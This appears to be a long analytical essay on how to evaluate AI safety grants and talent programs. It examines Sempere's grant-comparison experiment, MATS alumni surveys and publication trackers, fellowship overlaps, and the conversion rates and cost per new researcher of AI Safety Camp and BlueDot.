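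Some of the trouble came from the comparisons themselves. One judge's answers in the app imply four different values for the Oxford grant relative to the grant to Ought, depending on which other grants are used as stepping stones:

| Route from Ought to Oxford | Calculation | Oxford's value as a multiple of Ought's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct comparison | | 400 |
| Through AI Impacts | 109 × 40 | 4,300 |
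| Through the AI Fellowship | 248 × 33 | 8,100 |
| Through AI Impacts, then the fellowship | 109 × 14 × 33 | 50,000 |

The judge ranked the four grants consistently, with Oxford far ahead by every route. But the highest multiple is more than 100 times the lowest, and the judge's range for the direct comparison, 100 to 1,000, excludes the other three results.

Sempere thought most of the ranges were too narrow, often covering only a factor of ten. The judges may have been giving ranges for expected value, which would be narrower than ranges for what actually happened.

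Harmful grants caused a separate problem because Sempere combined ratios using the geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. This works badly when some estimates are negative, since the geometric mean of −2 and 8 would be the square root of −16. He had not planned for negative values, and they "wrought havoc" on the combined estimates. Ratios are also ambiguous when values can be negative. If A is worth three times as much as B, A is the better grant if both did good and the worse one if both did harm. *Relative value functions*, a later proposal from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), where Sempere ran the experiment, therefore recommends recording a pair of values instead of a single ratio when either might be zero or negative.

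### Value and value for money

Many of the judges attributed most of the value to a single grant. They widely agreed that several others were close to worthless, but disagreed about how much harm any had done. Sempere described the pattern as similar to the 80/20 rule but a bit flatter. This fits the belief that impact is heavy-tailed, although errors in the judges' estimates would also make the grants' values look further apart than they were.

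The judges estimated total value, but a funder also needs to know what each grant cost. Before the discussion, one judge gave the Oxford grant 71 points out of 100 and the two students' scholarships 21.2. By this estimate, the Oxford grant was worth 3.3 times as much as the scholarships, but it also cost 2.7 times as much.

| | Oxford grant | Scholarships | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 71 points | 21.2 points | 3.3 |
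| Cost | $429,770 | $159,000 | 2.7 |
| Points per $100,000 | 16.5 | 13.3 | 1.2 |

Per dollar, the two grants were almost equally good, and the difference between them is tiny compared with the errors in the estimates.

Dividing by cost can also widen a gap. The same judge gave the other seven grants 7.8 points in total, or 1.1 each on average, so the Oxford grant was worth 64 times their average. Together they cost about $3.6 million, or 0.22 points per $100,000, so the Oxford grant was 75 times as good per dollar. By this judge's estimates, then, two grants were excellent purchases and the large sum spent on the others achieved little. A funder who saw only the points would think only one grant was outstanding.

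### Fifteen works of research

Sempere had tested the app six months earlier on research works, which the judges knew better than the grants. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers each spent one to two hours comparing 15 works, ranging from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum to the paper in which Claude Shannon founded information theory. Four of the six later judged the grants.

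The researchers ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable some were than others, and therefore about how heavy the tail is. In Fin Moorhouse's estimates, the best work was about 130,000 times as valuable as the worst (5.1 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). In Gavin Leech's, it was about 4 trillion times as valuable (12.6 orders of magnitude). The average range across the researchers was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

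Leech explained in a comment how such ratios arise. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had 100,000 times as many readers as a short wiki entry on the list, dealt with an issue more than 1,000 times as important, and made 1,000 times as many new points. The product of these factors is 100 billion. Each factor sounds reasonable, but if all three are ten times too high, the product is 1,000 times too high.

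The researchers also contradicted themselves. When Misha Yagudin compared two works directly, he valued one at 33 times the other, but a chain of his other comparisons implied 400 times. Leech tried hard to be consistent, but still valued one work at either 10 or 50,000 times another, depending on the comparisons used.

Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, reanalyzed the data with a regression in which each judge has a fixed value in mind for every work and reports the ratios with some error:

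log(reported ratio of A to B) = log(value of A) − log(value of B) + error

The standard deviation of the error measures how inconsistent a judge is. For five of the researchers it was between 0.86 and 1.04 on the natural log scale, so a typical answer differed from that person's own fitted values by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Leech's was 2.22, a factor of about 9, but it fell to 0.87 when Moss removed four outlying answers. Moss advises judges not to aim for consistency, because adjusting new answers to match old ones makes the later comparisons less informative.

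Moss was more impressed than Sempere by how well the researchers agreed. The six scored 0.70 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, with pairs ranging from 0.40 to 0.91. The choice of works probably raised the score, since almost anyone would rank Shannon's paper far above a forum comment. It is harder to agree on the relative value of nine grants to serious AI safety projects. Even for Shannon's paper, the combined estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 44 to 10,740 times the value of the reference work, a paper on how measures fail once people optimize for them.

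Linch Zhang, one of the six, commented that he had little sense of a work's counterfactual impact unless he had thought hard about it. He thought most of the impact of research depends on whether it caused a few specific things, such as a funder making a better decision.

### Whether agreement means accuracy

After discussing the grants, the judges gave 90% intervals that mostly overlapped, but this is a weak form of agreement because a wide interval overlaps with almost anything. For the Oxford grant, all six intervals contained the values from 48 to 54, and the widest was 0.1 to 1,000. One judge answered −16 to 54 and so thought the grant might have done harm, while the judge with the narrowest interval, 48 to 90, was confident that it was worth about half the total or more.

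The final estimates may also look more consistent because of how Sempere asked for them. Someone who divides 100 points among nine grants gives each grant one value, so comparisons between pairs of grants cannot contradict each other. The estimates from before the discussion were means and those from after it were medians, so it is hard to tell how much the judges' views changed. There were also clear errors, such as one judge's final interval of 250 to 320 for the AI Fellowship, which a reader noticed did not include that judge's median of 35.

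A discussion might improve the estimates by letting judges share what they know. One judge may know that a seminar series ended without visible results, or that a student's work would have been hard to replace, and the others should revise their estimates when they hear it. Leech had suggested adding a discussion for this reason after the earlier experiment, expecting it to uncover the facts behind the largest disagreements. He also warned that it would be less useful if some participants were more persuasive, more easily led or of higher status than others.

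Before the judges started, Sempere gave them a briefing on the grants that included some of his opinions. Some judges said they had paid little attention to his opinions, but others found them useful. He admitted that the briefing might have anchored their estimates, so that they started from his view and did not move far enough from it. He was not very worried, because forecasters also anchor on base rates, and he thought anchoring did no harm if the starting point was accurate. A reader replied that Sempere would naturally think so, since the opinions were his.

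Averaging judges' estimates cannot remove errors they share. If six judges are each typically wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, and their errors are independent, their geometric mean is typically wrong by a factor of only about 2.6. But if they all make the same factor-of-10 error because they trusted the same briefing, they will agree perfectly and their geometric mean will still be wrong by a factor of 10.

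Sempere considered the convergence a weak sign of accuracy. That seems right, and perhaps a little generous, because the judges were his friends and colleagues and had read the same briefing. One of them said afterwards that the agreement had come mostly from common sense and from people moving points between grants, and that the pairwise comparisons had contributed nothing. Another called the results mediocre, but a good basis for better work. The experiment does show fairly clearly how unreliable a single judge's quick estimate is, which can be seen without knowing the true values.

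Adding more judges would not be enough to solve the problem. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* is based on 50 usable responses from people with experience in AI safety, who valued hypothetical goods in units of one extra technical researcher. Separating technical people from policy people, or giving more weight to the more experienced, hardly changed the answers. Yet the median values implied that improving US AI policy by 5 percentage points was worth about the same as 32.5 good makers of explanatory videos. One reader found this extremely implausible, and another replied that it depended entirely on what "5 percentage points" meant.

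Forecasts about events are easier to check. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts*, updated in July 2026, estimate how the chance of a specific result depends on how much a donor gives. For Forethought, a research organization, the result is that by the end of 2028, two official documents from governments or leading AI labs cite its new work as a basis for action. Like most of Open Philanthropy's predictions, these forecasts are about milestones, not value.

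### The cost, and what a second panel would add

The experiment took 20 to 40 hours, including Sempere's own time. He put this at 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant and hoped that practice could bring it down to one hour. At $100 an hour, evaluating a grant would cost $260 to $490, or about 1% of an average LTFF grant. Sempere guessed that funders connected with effective altruism made 300 to 1,000 grants a year, and that one or two full-time workers, or even one half-time worker, could evaluate them all. That staffing estimate is probably optimistic for small grants. He chose judges who already knew Open Philanthropy's grants because they would otherwise have needed too much time for research, but few people know what a typical LTFF grantee did.

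Sempere recommended a slower method for important decisions. The evaluator writes out how a grant might reduce risk and puts a number on each step. He tried this on the Oxford research group, using a 12% chance that someone builds human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain if it happens at all, and a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it if it is built there. He assumed that the group's work would raise the chance of a good outcome in that case from 50% to 55%. Multiplying the three chances by the 5-point increase gives a reduction in existential risk of 0.16 percentage points. Sempere got half that, 0.081 points, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges, he got 0.52 points.

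These estimates are no more reliable than the judges' points, but other people can find their flaws more easily than they could with a bare score of 71 points. Anyone can find the arithmetic slip or replace the 12% with another figure. One reader objected that the calculation left out field-building, which they considered the group's main source of impact.

Sempere suggested checking the judges' estimates against those of a separate group, or of one person with good judgment, working independently. A second panel would need a purely factual briefing and should not see the first panel's numbers. If the two panels agreed, anchoring and deference within the first panel would be much less likely to explain its estimates. Both panels could still share the assumptions of a small field, so some of the new judges should come from outside it. If the panels disagreed, the funder would learn how much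 its results depended on whom it asked. The second panel would take roughly another 20 to 40 hours, which is very little time for evaluating grants that cost over $4 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund does something similar when it chooses new grants. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how 12 evaluators in three groups specified how valuable additional money would be to each applicant, and adjusted their figures during discussions. The main group recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, an AI safety research organization, while the group focused on freedom recommended just over $1 million. For SecureDNA, a biosecurity project, the main group recommended $1.4 million and the freedom group $77,000. These gaps probably overstate how much the evaluators disagreed about value, because the groups had different mandates and one may have recommended less where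 it expected another to pay.

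## Tracking where alumni of training programs go

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators had to estimate how much good more money would do for each applicant. People who run training programs can begin by checking whether past participants now work in AI safety, which is easier. Several programs publish the share who do, and readers can easily interpret it as a success rate.

### How to count alumni

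Evaluators first need a complete list of participants, and they can make mistakes even at this step. GovAI, an AI policy research organization, runs three-month fellowships. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of fellows in 2025 as 74 in the director's introduction and 81 in the chapter on training.

The evaluators then define "working in AI safety". Before they see the data, they need to decide whether PhD students, unpaid researchers and engineers at AI companies count, because each choice can change the result by many percentage points.

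Programs can track what their alumni are doing by sending a survey or searching public profiles, mostly on LinkedIn. A search avoids response bias, but it misses work that leaves no public trace, as with Kairos's count, and gives wrong results when a profile is out of date. The best approach is to search for everyone and send a short message to those the search doesn't find.

The date matters because careers change quickly soon after a program. Ines, the engineer in the earlier example, is living on a grant three months after her fellowship but working at a lab a year after it. Comparing cohorts fairly therefore requires data collected the same number of months after each one ended.

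Evaluators will be unable to trace some alumni. They should report how many and keep them in the total, because leaving them out means assuming that they are doing as well as those who were traced.

### The MATS survey of 2024

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied (46%), 49% said they were working or interning on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or control (preventing harm from systems that don't). Another 29% said they were doing alignment research independently. MATS combined the two groups in the 78% figure at the top of its summary.

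A 46% response rate with 72 replies implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 did not answer. The 78% of respondents who worked in the field were 56 people. The total number of alumni in the field depends on how many of the other 85 also worked in it.

| Share of the 85 who worked in the field | Alumni in the field | Share of all 157 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56 | 36% |
| Half the respondents' rate (39%) | 89 | 57% |
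| The respondents' rate (78%) | 122 | 78% |
| All | 141 | 90% |

In general, suppose a share r of alumni reply, a share p of those who reply work in the field, and a share q of the others do. Then:

true share = r × p + (1 − r) × q

For the MATS survey this comes to 0.36 + 0.54q. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, the range is 54 percentage points wide, which is the share of alumni who did not reply. A program ten times as large with the same response rate would have an equally wide range.

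Neither extreme is likely. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey from their old fellowship, so the true share was probably below 78%, but busy researchers ignore surveys too. Under a stricter definition that counts only the 35 people with a job or internship, the bounds fall to 22% and 76%.

MATS could have narrowed the range by looking up where alumni worked. When a reader asked how many were at AI labs, MATS said it was researching each person's employer separately, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public.

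The survey's figure for the share of alumni working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful) depended on which alumni were included and when the data were finalized. MATS first reported 7% of respondents, or five people, and later corrected this to 1.4%, or one person. Two of the five had finished the program too late to be included in the report. Another two were eligible but first responded in September 2024, after MATS had finalized the data for its statistics. Adding those two back would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS thought this would be misleading because several other late respondents would still be missing.

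### The survey of 2025

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and published the results in May 2026 as part of an analysis of how it selects fellows (MATS, 2026). The 123 replies lean towards successful alumni, and MATS suggests using the results only as an upper bound.

The table of results covers 106 respondents from the fourth cohort onwards. Its rows add up to 101 respondents, or 95%, who worked at an AI safety organization. The survey had 123 respondents in total, out of about 446 people who had taken part in MATS by the following winter, so the response rate was roughly 28%. If the 95% held for all 123, the share among all alumni could be anything from 26% to 99%, depending on how many non-respondents worked at such organizations.

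The written takeaways beside the tables contradict them in places. According to the takeaways, MATS found that 50–80% or more of respondents worked at AI safety organizations, but the lowest figure for any cohort in the table is 83%. The takeaways also describe professional connections and a stronger résumé as the dominant benefits, with skills named less often. In the table, skills come first:

| Benefit of MATS | Respondents who named it |
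| --- | --- |
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Adding together the mentions of the résumé, connections and references gives 75, against 32 for skills, which partly supports the takeaway. But some respondents named more than one benefit, so the 75 mentions may come from far fewer than 75 people. In the tables, which are more reliable than the takeaway, respondents named skills more often than any other benefit.

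The column for people working at a "frontier lab", a company that builds the most capable AI models, is hard to believe. It lists between 50% and 100% of every cohort. In the latest cohort, 94% worked at an AI safety organization and 100% at a frontier lab, which is possible only if nearly everyone's employer counts as both.

An earlier follow-up gives a very different picture of some of the same people. MATS lets fellows apply to continue their research after the main program, and "5.1" is the extension of cohort 5. Thirty-six fellows took part in 5.1, which ended in July 2024. About five months later, MATS reached 18 of them by survey or interview and found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 17% had no job. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to and did. Four people from 5.1 answered the 2025 survey, and all four are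 listed as working both at an AI safety organization and at a frontier lab. Some of the group may have found jobs in the meantime, but four people who chose to answer are a poor guide to the other 32.

The survey was also too early to show much about where the fellowship led people in the summer 2025 cohort. They make up 33 of the 106 people in the table, and they must have answered during their fellowship or soon after it. All but one reported working at an AI safety organization. Excluding them hardly changes the overall share, which stays at about 95%.

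### Publications, and the time they take

MATS also keeps a tracker of its fellows' papers, which avoids response bias. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports the results and tests whether application scores predict who publishes. The tracker shows at least one publication since the program for 31 of 33 fellows from cohort 6.1 (94%) and 12 of 87 from cohort 9 (14%). Cohort 9 is more recent and has had less time to publish, so this difference does not by itself show a decline.

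Most of the gap is probably due to differences in how long fellows have had to publish. MATS estimated that fellows from cohort 9 had had about six months, while those from cohort 6 had had about two years. Getting results and writing them up takes time, and conferences then take months to review a paper.

Selection accounts for some of the rest. The tracker lists each fellow only under their latest cohort, so the "6.1" row contains the people who stayed for the extension and the "6.0" row those who did not. In 2024 MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants for the extension, based on their mentors' support, their research plans and whether they had found funding. The accepted fellows began with more promising projects and then got four more months to finish them. The tracker does not yet separate those who stayed from cohort 9, so combining the two rows for each earlier cohort gives a fairer comparison.

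| Cohort | Main program only | Stayed for the extension | Whole cohort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (winter 2024) | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 | 65% |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 | 76% |
| 7 (winter 2025) | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 | 77% |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 | 59% |
| 9 (winter 2026) | 12 of 87 | Not yet separate | 14% |

The three oldest cohorts have similar publication rates, and the rate falls only for cohorts that have had less time to publish. One would expect this if the program hadn't changed, but a real decline in cohort 9 would look the same at this point. MATS could find out sooner whether there was a decline by counting, for every cohort, only the papers that appeared within six months of the end of the program.

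The tracker is also incomplete. According to MATS's *Winter 2024*, cohort 5 had 63 fellows, but the tracker lists only 51 under it. Some of the other 12 may be listed under a later cohort because they returned for it. If none of the 12 published, the cohort's true publication rate is 52%, and if all of them did, it is 71%. This 19-point range is much narrower than the range for either survey.

### The same people on several lists

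Each figure so far comes from one program counting its own alumni. Christopher Clay instead collected 647 profiles, mostly from LinkedIn, of people who had been through at least one of nine AI safety and governance fellowships. He chose programs that he thought could lead directly to a job, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal.

Clay found that 139 of the 647 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so at least 13 had done both, which means they had done at least three programs.

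| Fellowship | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA fellows often went on to another program, while MATS fellows more often had already attended one. Thirteen people had moved directly between ERA and GovAI, 13 between MATS and SPAR, and nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp.

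Overlaps like these lead to double counting. Clay estimated that 80% of the fellows, or 518 people, were still working in AI safety. If 21.5% of those had also done a second fellowship, 111 people would appear in at least two programs' results, and a donor who added up the programs' successes would get at least 629. The true overlap is probably larger, because people often leave their less prestigious programs off LinkedIn. Clay's own rows for the nine fellowships add up to 665 profiles, 18 more than his total, presumably because some people appear under two programs.

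*2026 AI Policy Fellows*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes one fellow as a former Intel engineer who recently completed MATS.

Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows did another fellowship afterwards. Some readers disagreed. One compared it to students doing several internships before they graduate, and another pointed out that if a fellowship is three months of funding and mentoring, some people will need six. Both views can be right for different people. If someone learns new skills in a second program, the two programs should share the credit, but if they are filling time until a job comes up, the second program has mostly given them an income.

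His 80% figure is less reliable than his count of overlaps. He extracted the data with AI tools and used his own judgment to decide who counted, without a formal definition of working in AI safety. He admitted to "eyeballing it a bit" and called the result a rough indication. He also estimated that his profiles covered only a third to a half of all alumni. The true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90% if they covered half, and from 27% to 93% if they covered a third. People who leave AI safety have less reason to keep a safety fellowship on their profile, so the missing alumni are probably less likely to work in the field than those he found.

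Clay was reassured that MATS had published a very similar figure for its own alumni. But MATS alumni made up a third of his sample, and both figures may use equally generous definitions, so the agreement supports his figure less than it seems to.

### What counts as working in AI safety

The MATS follow-up of 18 extension fellows shows how much depends on the definition, because it reports several outcomes for the same people.

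| What counts | People | Share of 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A job at a technical safety organization | 1 | 6% |
| Full-time work on AI safety | 11 | 61% |
| Any safety-related work | 15 | 83% |

A program could put any of these in its brochure. (Elsewhere in the same document, MATS writes that about 17% found work at established organizations, which may include some outside AI safety.)

Independent research explains much of the difference. Six of the 18 were doing it, as were 21 of the 56 people whom MATS counted as working on alignment in 2024. The category covers both a researcher with a year's grant and someone living on savings while applying for jobs. There is a case for counting both, since unpaid work can be good and many early AI safety researchers had no employer. But a salary or grant shows that someone else thought the work was worth paying for, and unpaid research is hard to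 keep up, which fellows in the extension told MATS they worried about. Evaluators could ask who pays for the research and report funded and unfunded researchers separately.

Jobs at AI companies are harder to evaluate, because people in the field disagree about whether some of them do good or harm. Three alumni of the first four MATS programs classed their own work as AI capabilities, and MATS quoted their job descriptions. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a language model. Another did "alignment and pretraining" there. The third was at a startup incubator, working on companies meant to improve AI safety. Many evaluators would have classed the third person's work as safety and might have split the second's between safety and capabilities. Alumni on labs' safety teams mostly chose the alignment category, but some also ticked capabilities.

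A reader of Clay's post thought the most important figure missing from it was the number of alumni at frontier labs. Clay replied with an estimate of 4.5%, or about 30 fellows, not counting people explicitly on safety teams. How much this matters depends on how much harm such a job does. Of every 100 fellows, about 80 would be in AI safety and four or five in other jobs at frontier labs. Someone who thinks each of those jobs does as much harm as ten safety researchers do good would subtract 45 from the 80, while someone who thinks the jobs are harmless would subtract nothing. A program can't settle that disagreement, but it can publish the number so that readers can apply their own view.

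It is also unclear whether alumni who go on to another fellowship should count as placed. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, lists Anthropic's fellowship among the places where its alumni have gone on to work. *Inside Pivotal*, an event page for prospective applicants from Pivotal and BlueDot Impact, includes MATS in a similar list. These fellows are still in the field, and getting into a more selective program is a kind of success. But they don't yet have a lasting job, and counting them as placed would hide how many never get one.

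The problem is worse when alumni's next position is with the same program. MATS says about three quarters of its fellows now stay for an extension of 6 to 12 months, so a check six months after the main program would find many of them doing full-time safety research funded by MATS. In August 2026 MATS opened applications for a Residency of up to two years, with one track open to alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab". Alumni in the Residency are doing AI safety research, but that isn't evidence that anyone outside MATS wanted to employ them.

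### What the programs published in 2026

The headline figures for 2026 cover different groups of people and count different things. In its call for autumn applications, MATS stated that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 worked directly in AI safety or security. Its earlier call for summer applications gave the same figure for "alumni", with no cut-off date, and its website now gives 75%. The drop may only reflect a change in who was counted.

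MATS has a good reason for the cut-off, since many recent fellows are still in an extension, but it means the 80% figure covers less than half of the people MATS has trained. The first four programs had about 157 alumni, the fifth had 63 and the sixth had at least 75, for a total of roughly 300 out of more than 630.

GovAI reported in early 2026 that about 60% of its alumni had a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. This figure has the clearest timing of those in this section. Most of the other 40% were in graduate school, temporary roles or other fields. GovAI counts AI safety work outside governance as another field, so a fellow who becomes a technical safety researcher lowers its figure but would raise MATS's. None of the 2025 fellows had reached the one-year mark when GovAI wrote its report, so the 60% covers only earlier, much smaller cohorts. GovAI has since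 built its first full database of alumni careers.

Anthropic uses a narrower measure for its own fellowship, which has had more than 200 participants since early 2025. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time on AI safety at Anthropic. This figure is easy to verify and leaves little room for a generous definition. But Anthropic also makes the hiring decisions, so the figure partly measures how many people it wanted to recruit. Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows work on safety elsewhere, but doesn't give a number.

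Pivotal and ERA list successes instead of reporting what share of their alumni succeeded. Pivotal names nine places where some of its 129 alumni have gone. ERA, a fellowship that has supported more than 200 people, names 27 of them and their employers in *Alumni outcomes*, which is at most 14%. ERA presents these 27 as a selection, so readers can't infer from the list how fellows did overall. Lists also go out of date. ERA's list has one alumna at GovAI, but her profile higher up on the same page has her at Microsoft.

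| Program | Published result | Who was counted | What counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS | 80% | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | Direct work in AI safety or security |
| GovAI | About 60% | Alumni a year after their fellowship | Longer-term role in AI governance |
| Anthropic | Over 35% | Fellows from past cohorts | Full-time safety work at Anthropic |
| Pivotal | No share | Some of 129 alumni | Destinations, including a further fellowship |
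| ERA | No share | 27 of more than 200 fellows | Work on risks from frontier AI |

The percentages in this table are very weak evidence of which program is best, because the programs count different outcomes. Anthropic's figure would be higher if it included fellows' jobs at other safety organizations, and GovAI's would be higher if it included technical safety work. BlueDot and AI Safety Camp also track their alumni, and AI Safety Camp's results have been used to estimate how many people would have entered the field anyway.

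### Why jobs don't measure the quality of research

Suppose two cohorts of 20 each place 15 people in AI safety jobs. In one, three of the 15 make discoveries that change how AI companies train their models. In the other, all 15 write competent papers that nobody uses. Both cohorts have a placement rate of 75%, so the rate doesn't reflect this difference in impact, just as Sempere's grades didn't for grants.

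A job offer shows that an employer thought well of the candidate. But the employer decides before the research exists, and how selective it can be depends on the number of vacancies. The field nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2025. A program of constant quality would probably place more of its fellows while organizations are growing that fast than after they stop growing.

MATS mentors rate each fellow's performance, which provides some evidence on quality. In cohorts 6 to 9, they put about 25–35% of fellows in the "high quality" group, while 75–80% of alumni work in the field. So placement counts include, as equal successes, many people who did not especially impress their mentors. The ratings are rough, however, because mentors mostly gave similar scores on the four aspects of a fellow's work they were meant to rate separately, which suggests a single overall impression.

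Publications are more direct evidence of alumni's research than their jobs are. In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS, but the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, which needs no review. The percentage also doesn't reflect how often the work is cited. Among the papers MATS lists for its winter 2024 cohort, one has 449 citations and shows that language models asked to grade texts tend to prefer those they wrote themselves. Another, a theoretical paper about programs that learn simple rule-based environments, has three citations.

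Citations don't reliably show which research is better either, since they depend on how many people work on a topic, and far more people use language models as graders than work on that branch of theory. To judge quality, a program could ask experts to read a random sample of its alumni's work two years later, without telling them which program the authors attended. At three hours a paper and $100 an hour, two readers for each of 50 papers would cost $30,000, about as much as the stipends MATS pays to two fellows.

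## Estimating who would have entered the field anyway, and the cost per new researcher

A program's placement rate includes alumni who would have entered AI safety anyway. Evaluators have to exclude them to get the conversion rate, the share of participants who became AI safety researchers because of the program. Dividing the program's budget by the number of these participants gives the cost per new researcher, which donors can compare with other uses of their money.

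Thomas-Walters audited 17 programs in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* and found that only one had published its full cost per outcome. None had committed to its outcome measures before a cohort started, so all of them could choose how to define their outcomes after seeing the results. For AI Safety Camp, the choice of definition changes the conversion rate by a factor of 13.

### Four conversion rates for AI Safety Camp

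AI Safety Camp's organizers commissioned the research firm Arb Research to assess the program, and Holton and Yagudin published the results in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024). They surveyed people from every camp, and 24 of the 249 participants replied. To counter response bias, Arb also looked up the careers of 101 people from camps 4 to 6. Those camps were all online and had ended long enough ago for later research to appear.

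| Conversion rate | Calculation | Who counts as a convert | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20.8% | 21 of 101 tracked | People whose first publication on AI or AI safety came after the camp | None of them would have published without the camp |
| 7.9% | 8 of 101 tracked | The same people, minus those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field | Only those with experience would have entered anyway |
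| 16.7% | 4 of 24 replies | People who called the camp pivotal in starting alignment research | Respondents are typical, and right about themselves |
| 1.6% | 4 of 249 participants | The same four people | The camp converted nobody who didn't reply |

Papers from the camp project or from follow-on work did not count as later publications. Holton and Yagudin thought 7.9% was the most reasonable of the four, and gave a 70% chance that the camp would convert 5–10% of participants if it continued in the same form. Sam Holton, who led the work, had expected nearly everyone to be on a path into AI safety already, and was surprised to find several clear changes of direction.

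The two survey rates differ only in the assumption about the 225 people who did not reply. If those people were half as likely as the respondents to be converts, the rate for all participants would be 9.1%, which fits the 5–10% estimate. But the sample is tiny. With four converts among 24 respondents, chance alone gives the 16.7% rate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 36%. The interval for the 7.9% rate is 4% to 15%. Holton and Yagudin also give the number of respondents who called the camp pivotal as five in one place and four in another. With five, the survey rates rise to 20.8% and 2.0%.

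The 7.9% figure has a different weakness, because it uses research experience as a stand-in for intention. It counts a student who had planned a career in AI safety for years but had never done research, and excludes an engineer who had done some unpublished machine learning research but turned to safety only because of the camp. It also misses people who took policy or engineering jobs and never published. These errors push in opposite directions, so it is hard to say whether the figure is too high or too low.

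Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be assessed together. Holton agreed that the early in-person camps were different, and said this was why he trusted the figures for camps 4 to 6 more. The 7.9% may therefore be weak evidence about other camps. Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb and a camp alumnus, said the main benefit of his own camp was the encouragement to see himself as someone who could do this work, which he thought would be 20 times stronger in person.

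### From conversion rates to dollars

The cost calculation has three inputs:

cost per new researcher = budget ÷ (participants × conversion rate)

The organizers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants. Using conversion rates of 5% and 10%, they got four estimates of the cost per new researcher: $6,000, $12,000, $30,000 and $60,000. They used the middle two as their headline range. The table also includes the four measured rates.

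| Conversion rate | Cost at $60,000 a year | Cost at $300,000 a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20.8% (first publication after the camp) | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| 16.7% (called the camp pivotal) | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| 10% (Arb's upper estimate) | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 7.9% (no earlier research experience) | $7,600 | $37,900 |
| 5% (Arb's lower estimate) | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% (pivotal, out of all participants) | $37,000 | $187,000 |

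The highest cost per new researcher is 65 times the lowest, although every rate comes from the same assessment. The definition of a convert accounts for a factor of 13, and the budget accounts for the other factor of 5.

The headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 looks much more precise than this, partly because the low figure combines the small budget with the low conversion rate, and the high figure combines the large budget with the high rate. With a 7.5% conversion rate for both budgets, the range would be $8,000 to $40,000. Holton and Yagudin themselves use about $40,000 when they compare the cost of a new researcher with the cost of funding an existing one.

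They also apply a conversion rate from past camps to budgets for future ones. Camps 4 to 6 had about 34 participants each, while the ninth had 130. Someone who had assessed a later camp for the LTFF did not want to judge it by the record of earlier camps, because they thought its project leaders were markedly weaker than in earlier years.

*This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (AI Safety Camp, 2024), a fundraising post, did not mention these difficulties to donors. It gave the estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher as a preliminary result and asked readers to help the camp reach a threshold of $28,000. That sum would fund one or two new researchers at the headline range, but anywhere from about a seventh of one to almost ten at the extremes in the table.

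### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact evaluated one of its own courses in a similar way. It received 450 applications for its 2022 course on AI alignment and offered places to 342 people, at a cost of roughly £440 each, or about £150,000 in total. BlueDot estimated from the application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. It surveyed the alumni in January 2024 and also searched for them online. It found 123 working on AI safety roughly full-time, which is 36% of the 342 (BlueDot printed 37%).

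That is an increase of 105 people. Of these, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans.

| Who the course gets credit for | People | Share of students | Cost per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone now in the field | 123 | 36% | £1,200 |
| Everyone who entered after the course began | 105 | 31% | £1,400 |
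| Only those with no earlier plans to enter | 20 | 6% | £7,500 |

BlueDot does not claim to have converted the 85. It thinks the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better work in them. It first says that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course, but its conclusion counts all 20. If the course converted only 11, the cost rises to £13,700 each.

Even the figure of 20 is uncertain. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made many people take AI more seriously, so some of those with no plans in January 2022 might have entered the field without any course. BlueDot also admits that in 2022 it had no idea who was attending or doing the readings. Its count of 342 students includes everyone it offered a place, so someone who never turned up and later found a safety job would be one of its 123 "graduates".

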